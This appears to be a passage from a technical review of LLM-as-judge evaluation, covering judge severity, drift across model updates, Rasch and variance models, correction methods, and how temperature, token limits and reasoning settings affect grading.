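The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so success on the original three replacements proves little. They then froze the thresholds and tested them on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash. The audit recommended recalibration for both. When the researchers scored 220 more proposals with the GPT models, recalibration reduced the share of conflicting accept-or-reject decisions from 33% to 19%. They did not run this larger check on the DeepSeek pair.

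These trials used only the thresholds for resolution and for conflicting decisions. The test for a changed order would have flagged the GPT pair too, since the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 on the anchors, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs of the same version. It would also have flagged all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen. The audit can catch a collapse, but there is little evidence that it can tell a harmless amount of reordering from a serious one.

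Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift, because the evaluator selects them rather than sampling them at random. They overstated Gemma's shift, which was 0.30 SD on the anchors and 0.11 SD on the pool, and understated the GPT shift, which was 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the pool. There were too few replacements to estimate how often an update causes a collapse like Mistral's.

A one-time audit also misses changes that a provider makes without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the judge keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers while it grades new ones. If the scores on the fixed set move, the judge has changed, because the answers have not. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 fixed answers and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the change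 in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 fixed answers and one rescoring for every twenty new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of output.

### Updates to frontier judges

More capable models can shift even further. In November 2026, Guo had twenty frontier models review papers awaiting a decision at ICLR 2027 (*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 favouring acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus favoured fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5.

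Much of this difference looks like one Opus version scoring papers higher overall, rather than the two ranking them differently. When the models estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeat runs of the same version. Telling the judges that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not make their verdicts agree. With that instruction, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

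Guo also found scores almost as concentrated as Mistral's. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. On papers from the previous year's conference, their ratings were no better than chance at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, but their percentile estimates ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 66% and 72% of the time. The models could make distinctions that their four-point ratings did not show, so asking for a different kind of score may sometimes help when a judge gives nearly everything the same score.

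### Upgrades in pairwise comparison

An upgrade can change a judge's verdicts even when the judge only picks the better of two answers and has no score scale that could shift. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) tested two series of judges on three sets of pairwise comparisons and one set of scored answers. One series was Qwen3 at four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The other was four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

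Only two of the 18 upgrade steps tested on the pairwise sets brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. Both gains came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that move raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any of the three sets.

Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy and still give different verdicts. The significance test compares how many errors an upgrade fixes with how many it introduces. If a new judge corrected 40 of the 419 LLMBar verdicts and got 40 others wrong that the old one had right, the test would show no significant difference, even though 80 verdicts had changed. If the corrections favoured one system and the new errors hurt another, their ranking could change too.

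Better judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and still changed 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release in the study.

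## Twelve judges marking the same essays at different levels

Different models in use at the same time can also mark at different levels, much as human examiners do. In the preregistered audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had twelve models each mark the same 977 Brazilian essays three times. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and markers on public essay-correction websites had scored them. The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total from 0 to 1000.

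The table shows six of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Average gap from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart on the same essays, which is more than one full step on every criterion. Little is known about the website markers, who may have been generous. If they were, that would change how far each judge is from the right level without affecting the gaps between judges.

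Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on 1,400 English school essays from the ASAP collection, which includes scores from two trained raters. On each of four essay tasks, the two humans' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would be expected to spread out more than two people, but even after adjusting for this, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

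### Why correlation misses severity

All twelve correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had 0.53, although Sonnet marked 149 points lower. Someone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which marked 147 points too low. Constant offsets don't affect correlation, so calculating it on more essays would not reveal the problem.

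With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with Nova Lite.

Severity did not clearly change which judges looked best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. Unlike correlation, it is partly sensitive to severity. The audit estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to distinguish a swap from chance. That threshold came from shuffling the corrections among judges at random.

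This null result is weak evidence that severity is harmless, because the judges' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38 and the test could not detect a reversal smaller than about half that range. The result also applies only to the ranking of judges, not to the ranking of the systems a judge marks.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners have long had to correct for severe markers, and the usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, set it out for language models. It describes how likely a judge is to give the score $k$ instead of the score just below it:

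$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

- $\theta$ is the quality of the answer.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item, which in essay marking means how hard it is to score well on a given criterion.
- $\alpha$ is the severity of the judge.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving from $k-1$ up to $k$.

The threshold model from the start of this report uses the probability of scoring at least $k$, whereas this one compares neighbouring scores. Here, all judges also share the same thresholds and differ only in their severity, $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 divides the odds of giving the higher of any two neighbouring scores by $e$, or about 2.7. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a severity of 2.34 and Llama 3.3 70B had −0.38, so for the same essay and criterion, Llama's odds of giving the higher score were about 15 times Sonnet's.

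To illustrate the correction, suppose a judge with a severity of 2 scores answers from 1 to 5. The item difficulty is 0, and the thresholds for reaching 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The judge gives one answer an average score of 3.0 over many runs. Because the thresholds are symmetrical around 0, this average means the answer's quality equals the judge's severity, so its quality is also 2.

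The next step is to calculate the score a judge with a severity of 0 would be expected to give the same answer. The odds of a 4 over a 3 are $e^{2-1}$, or 2.7 to 1, and the odds of a 5 over a 4 are $e^{2-3}$, or 0.37 to 1. Combining the odds for every step gives a 1% chance of a 2, 21% of a 3, 57% of a 4 and 21% of a 5. The average is 3.98, so the correction adds almost a full point. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses the same method, with the average severity of its raters as the standard, and calls the result a "fair average".

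The correction is constant on the model's scale, but its size in points varies. If the severe judge gives another answer an average of 3.98, the answer's quality is 4 and its fair score is 4.71. This time the correction adds only 0.73 points because the score is closer to the maximum.

The statistical model did not fit the essay scores well. Each judge gave all five criterion scores in one response, and these scores were more alike than the model predicts for separate judgments. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a description and relies on the raw averages, which rank the judges in the same order as the model does.

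### Weak essays too high, strong essays too low

The judges' harshness also varied with essay quality. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Severe scale compression could explain this pattern, but regression to the mean would also produce it.

Suppose an essay deserves 500, but a human marker mistakenly gives it 350. That score puts the essay in the weakest fifth, and a judge that correctly gives it 500 seems 150 points too lenient. The weakest fifth contains many essays whose human scores are too low by chance, and the strongest fifth contains many whose scores are too high, so even a perfect judge would seem to avoid the ends of the scale.

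By a rough calculation, regression to the mean would explain about 40% to 70% of the compression if the website markers were as consistent as the trained ASAP raters, and more if they were less consistent. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the averages of the top and bottom fifths should be about 500 points apart. The ASAP raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and at that level of consistency luck would account for 23% to 38% of the distance, or 115 to 190 points. The compression was 278 points, measured as the change in the judges' gap from the human scores between the weakest and strongest fifths.

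The ASAP essays allow a cleaner test. Sunkavalli sorted them by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater, whose luck had no influence on the sorting. The results depended on the essay task:

- On one task, all eleven judges were harsher on better essays, with a median change of 0.72 points on a scale that spans 5.
- On another, all eleven again compressed the scale, by a median of 3.28 points out of 12.
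- A third task showed no compression.
- On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, the judges were more lenient on better essays.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers another way to separate the two effects. When the human score for an essay was one point higher, the judges' scores were only 0.29 to 0.44 points higher. But when one human rater's score was one point higher, a second human rater's was only 0.50 points higher. The judges did compress the scale, but much less than a comparison with a slope of 1 would suggest.

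### Clock drawings and chief executives

Compression can also occur when the rubric defines the end scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, May 2026) tested models as graders of a screening test for cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings, with about 100 at each score.

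GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but it often missed the lowest and highest scores. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had scored 5. Adding 30 example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, but its accuracy on the 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, reduced accuracy on the 5s to 5%.

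Regression to the mean affects this study too, because the researchers sorted the drawings by the human scores. As a control, they trained an image model on human-scored drawings and tested it on the same 597. GPT-5 erred towards the middle of the scale in 34% of its scores, compared with 26% for the trained model, so regression to the mean does not fully explain GPT-5's compression.

GPT-5 also had trouble telling good drawings from the best ones. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that humans had scored 4, but to only 22 that humans had scored 5. A judge that simply gave fewer top marks would still give most of them to the best drawings, so stretching GPT-5's scores to fill the scale would not fix this.

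In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of the roughly 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index. The prompt defined each of five bands as a fifth of the group, with 1 for the worst 20%. Nobody knows the true ranking, but by that definition a fifth of the executives must belong in each band. When the model rated them one at a time, it gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them, or one person, and a 2 to 3.4%. Rating them in groups of five raised the share of 1s only to 0.8%.

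The main problem here was that the model was lenient and gave the top bands freely. It may also have lacked a basis for comparison. When it rated job applications that another copy of it had written at five levels of quality, seeing them in groups of five was enough for it to put about 20% in each band. In a third experiment, the model rated workers on a typing task. The prompt gave each worker's result on part of the task, along with the average and spread for all workers, and the bias disappeared even though the model saw one worker at a time.

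### Splitting the variation into parts

When every judge marks every essay several times, the evaluator can split each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{essay} + \text{judge} + \text{judge-by-essay} + \text{repeat}$$

Suppose the average of all scores is 500. One essay averages 560 across the judges, and one judge averages 440 across the essays. The essay part is +60 and the judge part is −60, so we expect this judge to give this essay 500. If the judge scores the essay three times and gives it 530, 540 and 550, the average is 540, which is 40 points higher than expected for this pairing of judge and essay. The remaining differences of −10, 0 and +10 are noise between repeated calls.

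In the audit, differences between essays, including their topics, made up 60% of the total variance. Differences in judge severity made up 17%, judges' disagreements about particular essays or topics 15%, and variation between repeat calls 8%.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes absolute error, which applies to exact scores and includes judge severity, from relative error, which applies to rankings and excludes it. The following reliabilities, calculated from the audit's figures, are the share of variance that comes from the essays themselves.

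| Design | For ranking essays | For exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Calling three judges once each costs about the same as calling one judge three times, but it helps much more. These figures measure how well the scores would hold up with other judges, not whether they are correct. If all the judges overrate flowery writing, that error counts as a difference between essays.

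The share of score variance that comes from each source differs widely between tasks and judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, and differences between repeat calls accounted for 45% of the variance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between the texts explained 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 13% for integrity.

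### Judge offsets and sampling noise

A benchmark averages many scores, which shrinks most kinds of noise but not severity. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured the difference in March 2026. Five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and the same five models judged all the answers from 1 to 10. If one judge, picked at random, scores one answer to each of $n$ questions, the variance of a system's average score is

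$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

The variance terms cover differences between questions, differences between repeated answers to the same question, leftover noise, and the judges' offsets from the average of all five judges. For GPT-5.2's answers, the first three terms together contribute (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80, or 0.016, and the judge term contributes 0.339. After taking square roots, we find that sampling noise moves the average score by about 0.13 points and the choice of judge moves it by about 0.58. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the effect of sampling noise to 0.09 points but wouldn't change the effect of the judge.

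The researchers propose rotating the judges so that each one scores an equal share of the answers and their average offsets cancel out. This takes no more judge calls than using one judge. With five calls per question, a single judge picked a different best system from the full panel in 51% of simulated runs, compared with 20% for rotation. With 50 calls, the single judge still picked a different system about half the time, while rotation almost never did.

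The 51% overstates the problem, because the panel put Gemini 3 Flash only 0.03 points ahead of GPT-5.2. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support, a single judge picked a different winner than the panel in only 20% of runs. The panel average is not a human score, so rotating the judges cannot remove a bias that all five share.

The judges' severity must have varied between systems, because equal severity towards every system could not have changed the winner. As a judge, GPT-5.2 scored Qwen 2.5 7B about 1.04 points below the panel average but its own answers only about 0.05 below.

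### UK AISI's regression for automated graders

A regression can separate a judge's general severity from its treatment of particular systems. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe such a framework, which they developed at UK AISI. The framework builds on the threshold model and estimates what contributes to a grader's impression of an answer:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}}$$

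The grader term measures how severe the grader is, the system term measures how well the system did, and the last term measures how much a grader favours or penalises a particular system. An evaluator can add terms for individual questions. The method is Bayesian, so every estimate comes with a range of plausible values. If there are several human and model graders, the regression can treat them as samples from two groups, which gives steadier estimates for graders with few scores.

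We can illustrate the terms with rough equivalents in ordinary points, using GPT-5.2 as a judge on MT-Bench. Its severity was about 0.66 points, the average amount by which it scored the five systems below the panel. After correcting for severity, it still scored its own answers 0.61 points above the panel and Qwen's 0.38 below. This could be a preference for its own writing, or GPT-5.2 could be right and the other judges wrong. Only an outside reference, such as human scores, could show which.

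The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, which would normally suggest that their scores were useless. Alpha rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's severity from the model's predictions, so most of the disagreement came from some graders scoring consistently higher than others. All their examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such patterns but not how common the patterns are in real evaluations.

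The basic regression gives all graders the same cut points, as the Rasch model does. It can therefore represent a strict judge but not a judge that compresses the scale, because that judge would need its own cut points.

### When a constant correction is enough

If one judge marks every system and is equally severe with all of them, the differences between systems need no correction. Adjusting a judge's scores by a constant is useful when the scores must meet a pass mark, or when different judges marked different systems. This works if the gap between the judge's scores and human scores is about the same for weak and strong answers, for every criterion and for every system.

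Sunkavalli tested constant corrections on ENEM essays that weren't used to calculate them. Without a correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points. Shifting each judge's scores by its average gap from the human marks on 10 essays reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. At the pass mark of 600, correcting Nova Lite's scores reduced wrongful fails from 56% of all essays to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed.

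When a judge compresses the scale, a straight-line conversion can do better than a constant because it can stretch or shrink the scores as well as move them. On the ENEM essays it reduced the error slightly further, to 154. Matching percentiles, so that the judge's scores have the same distribution as the human ones, did worse, at 178. The audit puts this down to overfitting, but simple theory predicts nearly the same result even with unlimited data. If human scores have a standard deviation $s$ and correlate with the judge's scores at $r$, the typical errors are about

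$$\text{best straight line: } s\sqrt{1 - r^2} \qquad \text{matched distributions: } s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

With $s = 180$ and $r = 0.52$, these come to 154 and 176. The straight line has the smaller error because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average, which also compresses them. Matching percentiles restores the full spread and gets the overall pass rate about right. For Nova Lite, it produced 14% wrongful fails and 14% wrongful passes. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator cares more about individual scores or the share that pass.

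A correction can also fail when the task or the rubric changes. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient on the ENEM essays, but on the ASAP essays it scored an average of 19% of the score range below the human raters. Even on the same ENEM essays, asking for one overall score instead of five changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

A judge's severity can differ between criteria within a single rubric. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, severity differed significantly from the model's general level. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity would predict, but most were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Correcting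 each model's ratings by a single constant would therefore leave the hate speech ratings too high and, for most models, the ratings for dehumanisation, violence and genocide too low.

No general correction can fix a judge's mistakes about individual answers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and language-model ratings of news summaries. The quality estimates from the experts' ratings and the larger language models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69. The researchers then measured how far the ratings strayed from each Rasch model's predictions. The experts' ratings and the language models' ratings mostly strayed on different summaries and criteria, with a correlation of only 0.09.

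The most serious problem for a benchmark is a judge being harsher on some systems than on others, because this can change how the systems rank. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding judges reduces this error, but adding questions doesn't.

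## Temperature, reasoning effort and a token limit that created a false effect

Evaluators choose settings for both the judge and the models whose text it grades, and a mistake in either can produce a false finding about the judge. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a token limit that made one judge seem far worse at Turkish than at English.

Ballı measured judges' biases in English and Turkish. Each item paired a true answer about a text with a false one, and the judge had to choose the answer more faithful to the text. The English pairs came from HaluEval, a public benchmark. For the Turkish pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote both answers after reading the opening of a Wikipedia article. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2. GLM scored 0.96 on the English pairs and 0.64 on the Turkish ones, a gap of 32 percentage points.

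### Four checks that supported a false result

GLM scored 0.54 on the first 50 Turkish items. On 500 items it scored 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.68, so the low score was not due to chance.

Ballı then looked for a cause. The tokeniser was an unlikely one, because GLM's split Turkish text into fewer fragments than the other judges' did. A technical report on an earlier GLM model described training data that was mostly Chinese and English, which suggested that GLM had been trained on too little Turkish.

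Ballı then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote a new set of Turkish answers. GLM scored 1.00 on these and 0.61 on a set of 200 that DeepSeek had written. Both sets were in Turkish, so Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's false answers in particular. Those answers averaged about two words, compared with about 45 for Gemini's. Ballı fitted this clue into the theory too, reasoning that a very short answer gives a judge little information, which should hurt the judge with the weakest Turkish most.

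Ballı found the real cause only by reading the answers. None of DeepSeek's false answers was usable. About 81% were cut-off conversational openings such as "Tabii ki, iş..." (roughly "Of course, here..."), 12% repeated the true answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program used the same function for judging and for DeepSeek's writing, and that function stopped every response after five tokens. Five tokens are enough for a judge to reply A or B, but not to write a full sentence. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit, so they were complete.

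The limit also cut DeepSeek's true answers to an average of 2.1 words. This probably explains the identical pairs, because two answers that open with the same phrase become identical when cut off after five tokens.

### What changed after the repair

Ballı raised the token limit for writing to 300, kept the limit for judging at 5, and told the models not to open conversationally. The table shows the results for the Turkish items that DeepSeek wrote.

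| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usable false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of false answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's selection score | 0.61 (200 items) | 1.00 (80 items) |
| How often GLM chose the true answer | 84.5% | 99% |
| How often DeepSeek chose the true answer | 88% | 100% |

The 32-point gap is a difference in selection score, and it isn't entirely clear what that score measures. The paper's findings describe it as accuracy, but its methods section defines it as how often a judge gives the same verdict when the answers are labeled A and B as when they are labeled 1 and 2. Whichever it measures, the gap disappeared. A perfect score on 80 items rules out a large weakness in Turkish, but a judge with a true failure rate of about 3% could still get a perfect score.

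The fault also distorted a real preference. Ballı gave the judges a true answer in plain text and the same answer with a bullet point in front. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when a Turkish answer had one or two words, and 81% of the time when it had at least 16. The judges' preferences at first looked similar in Turkish and English because both sets happened to contain answers of about two words.

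### Reading the items before computing anything

Ballı proposes three checks for every combination of model, language and prompt that produces test items. The first is to read 15 to 20 items in full. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen items all look fine is $(1-p)^n$. To see at least one faulty item with probability $C$, a reader therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

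For 99% confidence, this means reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items will almost certainly expose a fault like the one in the Turkish set, but would miss a fault in 5% of items more than a third of the time.

The other two checks are to report the average length of the items and to count the defective ones: exact copies of the true answer, conversational openings and fragments of under three words. If about 10% or more of a group's items are defective, Ballı recommends repairing or dropping the group before computing any results.

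The "test oracle" in the paper's title is a software testing term for an easy, mechanical way to tell whether an output is correct. Ballı argues that false answers written by a language model have no such test, while false answers made by a fixed rule do. To demonstrate this, Ballı ran a program on 50 Turkish sentences that changed the first number in 30 of them and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged. Comparing the sentences before and after identified all 20.

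This contrast is somewhat overstated. The same comparison would have flagged the 12% of DeepSeek's false answers that copied the true one, and a word count would have flagged most of the others. Many providers report when the token limit cut off a response. Simple software could have caught this fault, and reading the answers is most useful for faults that nobody has thought to program a check for.

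### What temperature does to a score

Unlike a token limit, temperature acts on the probabilities from which the judge draws its score. If $p_i$ is the probability of score $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely scores likelier and unlikely scores rarer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a judge has a 10% chance of giving an answer a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely score, here a 4, approaches 100%.

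| Temperature | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 4.17 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes the score more repeatable, but it also changes the long-run average, here from 4.20 to 4.00. Evaluators should therefore use the same temperature for all the systems they compare. If the judge writes an explanation first, temperature also affects the explanation, so the effect on the score is harder to predict.

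### Why temperature 0 can still give different scores

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still vary slightly between runs. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The provider may also send the same request to different hardware on different days.

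These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, because they can then change which one is chosen. Everything the judge writes afterwards depends on that token, so a judge that explains itself before scoring may give a different argument and a different score. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because at temperature 0 there is no random draw for the seed to control.

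How much this matters depends on the judge, as the wide range of repeat rates in Chen and colleagues' study showed.

### How much the judge's temperature matters

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's scores varied when it graded the same answer repeatedly. The judge scored 30 answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, on a scale from −10 to +10. It scored each answer five times at each of three temperatures. Ten answers strongly opposed the user, ten came from a neutral prompt and ten were extremely sycophantic.

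| Temperature | Average standard deviation of an answer's five scores | Median standard deviation | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Even at a temperature of 1, the typical spread was only 5% of the 20-point range. The spread also varied greatly between answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the median spread was zero, which means that more than half of the answers got the same score all five times, so the scores of the others must have varied by more than a point on average.

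The steady correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bohacek and colleagues averaged the five scores before computing it, which removes much of the noise. The three groups of answers were also far apart. In the larger set that the 30 came from, the groups' average scores were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5, so a point of noise could rarely move an answer from one group's range to another's. Scoring each answer only once at a temperature of 1 could still easily put two similar answers in the wrong order.

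Temperature also had little effect on judges of AI agents. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges check whether an agent had planned the right tool calls, with the right inputs and in the right order. The judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria. The researchers measured the judges' alignment with a rule-based program as 100% minus the average gap between their grades. Across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, alignment changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 0.25 points for GPT-OSS-120B. These are averages over thousands of plans, so individual grades may have changed much more often, with changes toward and away from the program's grades roughly cancelling out.

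In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers matters much more than temperature. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair of six answers to each question, in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if swapping the answers did not reverse the verdict. Across five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 37.8% to 37.9% of pairs of similar quality, and a larger Qwen3 model on 40.5% to 41.5%.

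Random variation can explain only a small part of this inconsistency. Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a single verdict matches the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time. If both verdicts on a pair are that reliable, chance would make them conflict in at most about 6% of cases. The 97% is an average, and close pairs may be less stable, but most of the inconsistency must come from the order of the answers. Lowering the temperature makes the judge favor the same position more consistently.

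### A temperature test that looks like retest noise

The study that compared human and judge scores on three scales, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also varied the temperature. It concludes that agreement with humans is largely insensitive to temperature, but the numbers are less steady than those in the other studies. These are the intraclass correlations for one of the two judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

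| Scale | Temperature 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.764 | 0.749 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.784 |

On the 0 to 100 scale, agreement was lowest at a temperature of 0.7 and highest at 1.0. A real effect of temperature would be unlikely to reverse so sharply, so this looks more like variation between runs on a sample of 150 items.

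Those two runs differed by 0.080, while changing the scale made a difference of at most 0.072 for any of the study's six judges. At a temperature of 0.7, the 0 to 5 scale beat the 0 to 100 scale by 0.084. At 1.0, the setting in the main experiment, it trailed by 0.002. The result of comparing scales with one run each can therefore change when the runs are repeated, which is another reason to doubt that one ordinary scale is best.

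### Reasoning effort

Turning a judge's reasoning on or off made almost no difference in Verma and colleagues' study. They tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in 24 paired comparisons covering four agents, three difficulty levels, and prompts with and without the correct plan. Its alignment never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. The prompt asked for a one-sentence justification of every grade, so the judge wrote a brief explanation even with reasoning off.

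Changing the prompt had a larger effect in the same study. Asking Qwen3-32B for a separate grade on each criterion, instead of a free-form judgment, raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points when the judge could see the correct plan. With another judge and a weaker agent, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones.

More reasoning can still make a judge more consistent with itself. When Feng and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its pairwise verdicts became somewhat more consistent. This doesn't contradict the QwQ-32B result, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and a judge can become more consistent without agreeing better with a reference.

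Ballı switched off Gemini's hidden reasoning because it counts towards the token limit. If an evaluator raises the reasoning effort but not the limit, the judge may run out of tokens before giving a verdict, most likely on the difficult answers that require the longest reasoning.

### The judge's settings and the generator's settings

The model being graded has its own temperature and token limit, which affect its answers. At a high temperature, it may answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next. Judging one answer repeatedly can't measure this variation.

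Suppose a model's answers to a question differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the evaluator collects $m$ answers and has the judge score each one $k$ times, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{m} + \frac{0.6^2}{mk}}$$

Scoring one answer once gives an error of 1.17 points. Scoring it five times reduces the error only to 1.04. Scoring five different answers once each takes the same number of judge calls and reduces the error to 0.52, but it requires generating four more answers.

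*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) varied the generator's settings and kept the judging procedure the same. A small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions under each of three decoding configurations, for 300 answers in total. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges running on a local computer scored each answer three times.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human scores | Average gap from human scores |
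|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | +9.5 |

The judges' scores hardly varied between repeats, so averaging the repeats could not have brought the scores much closer to the human ones. The human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of free text.

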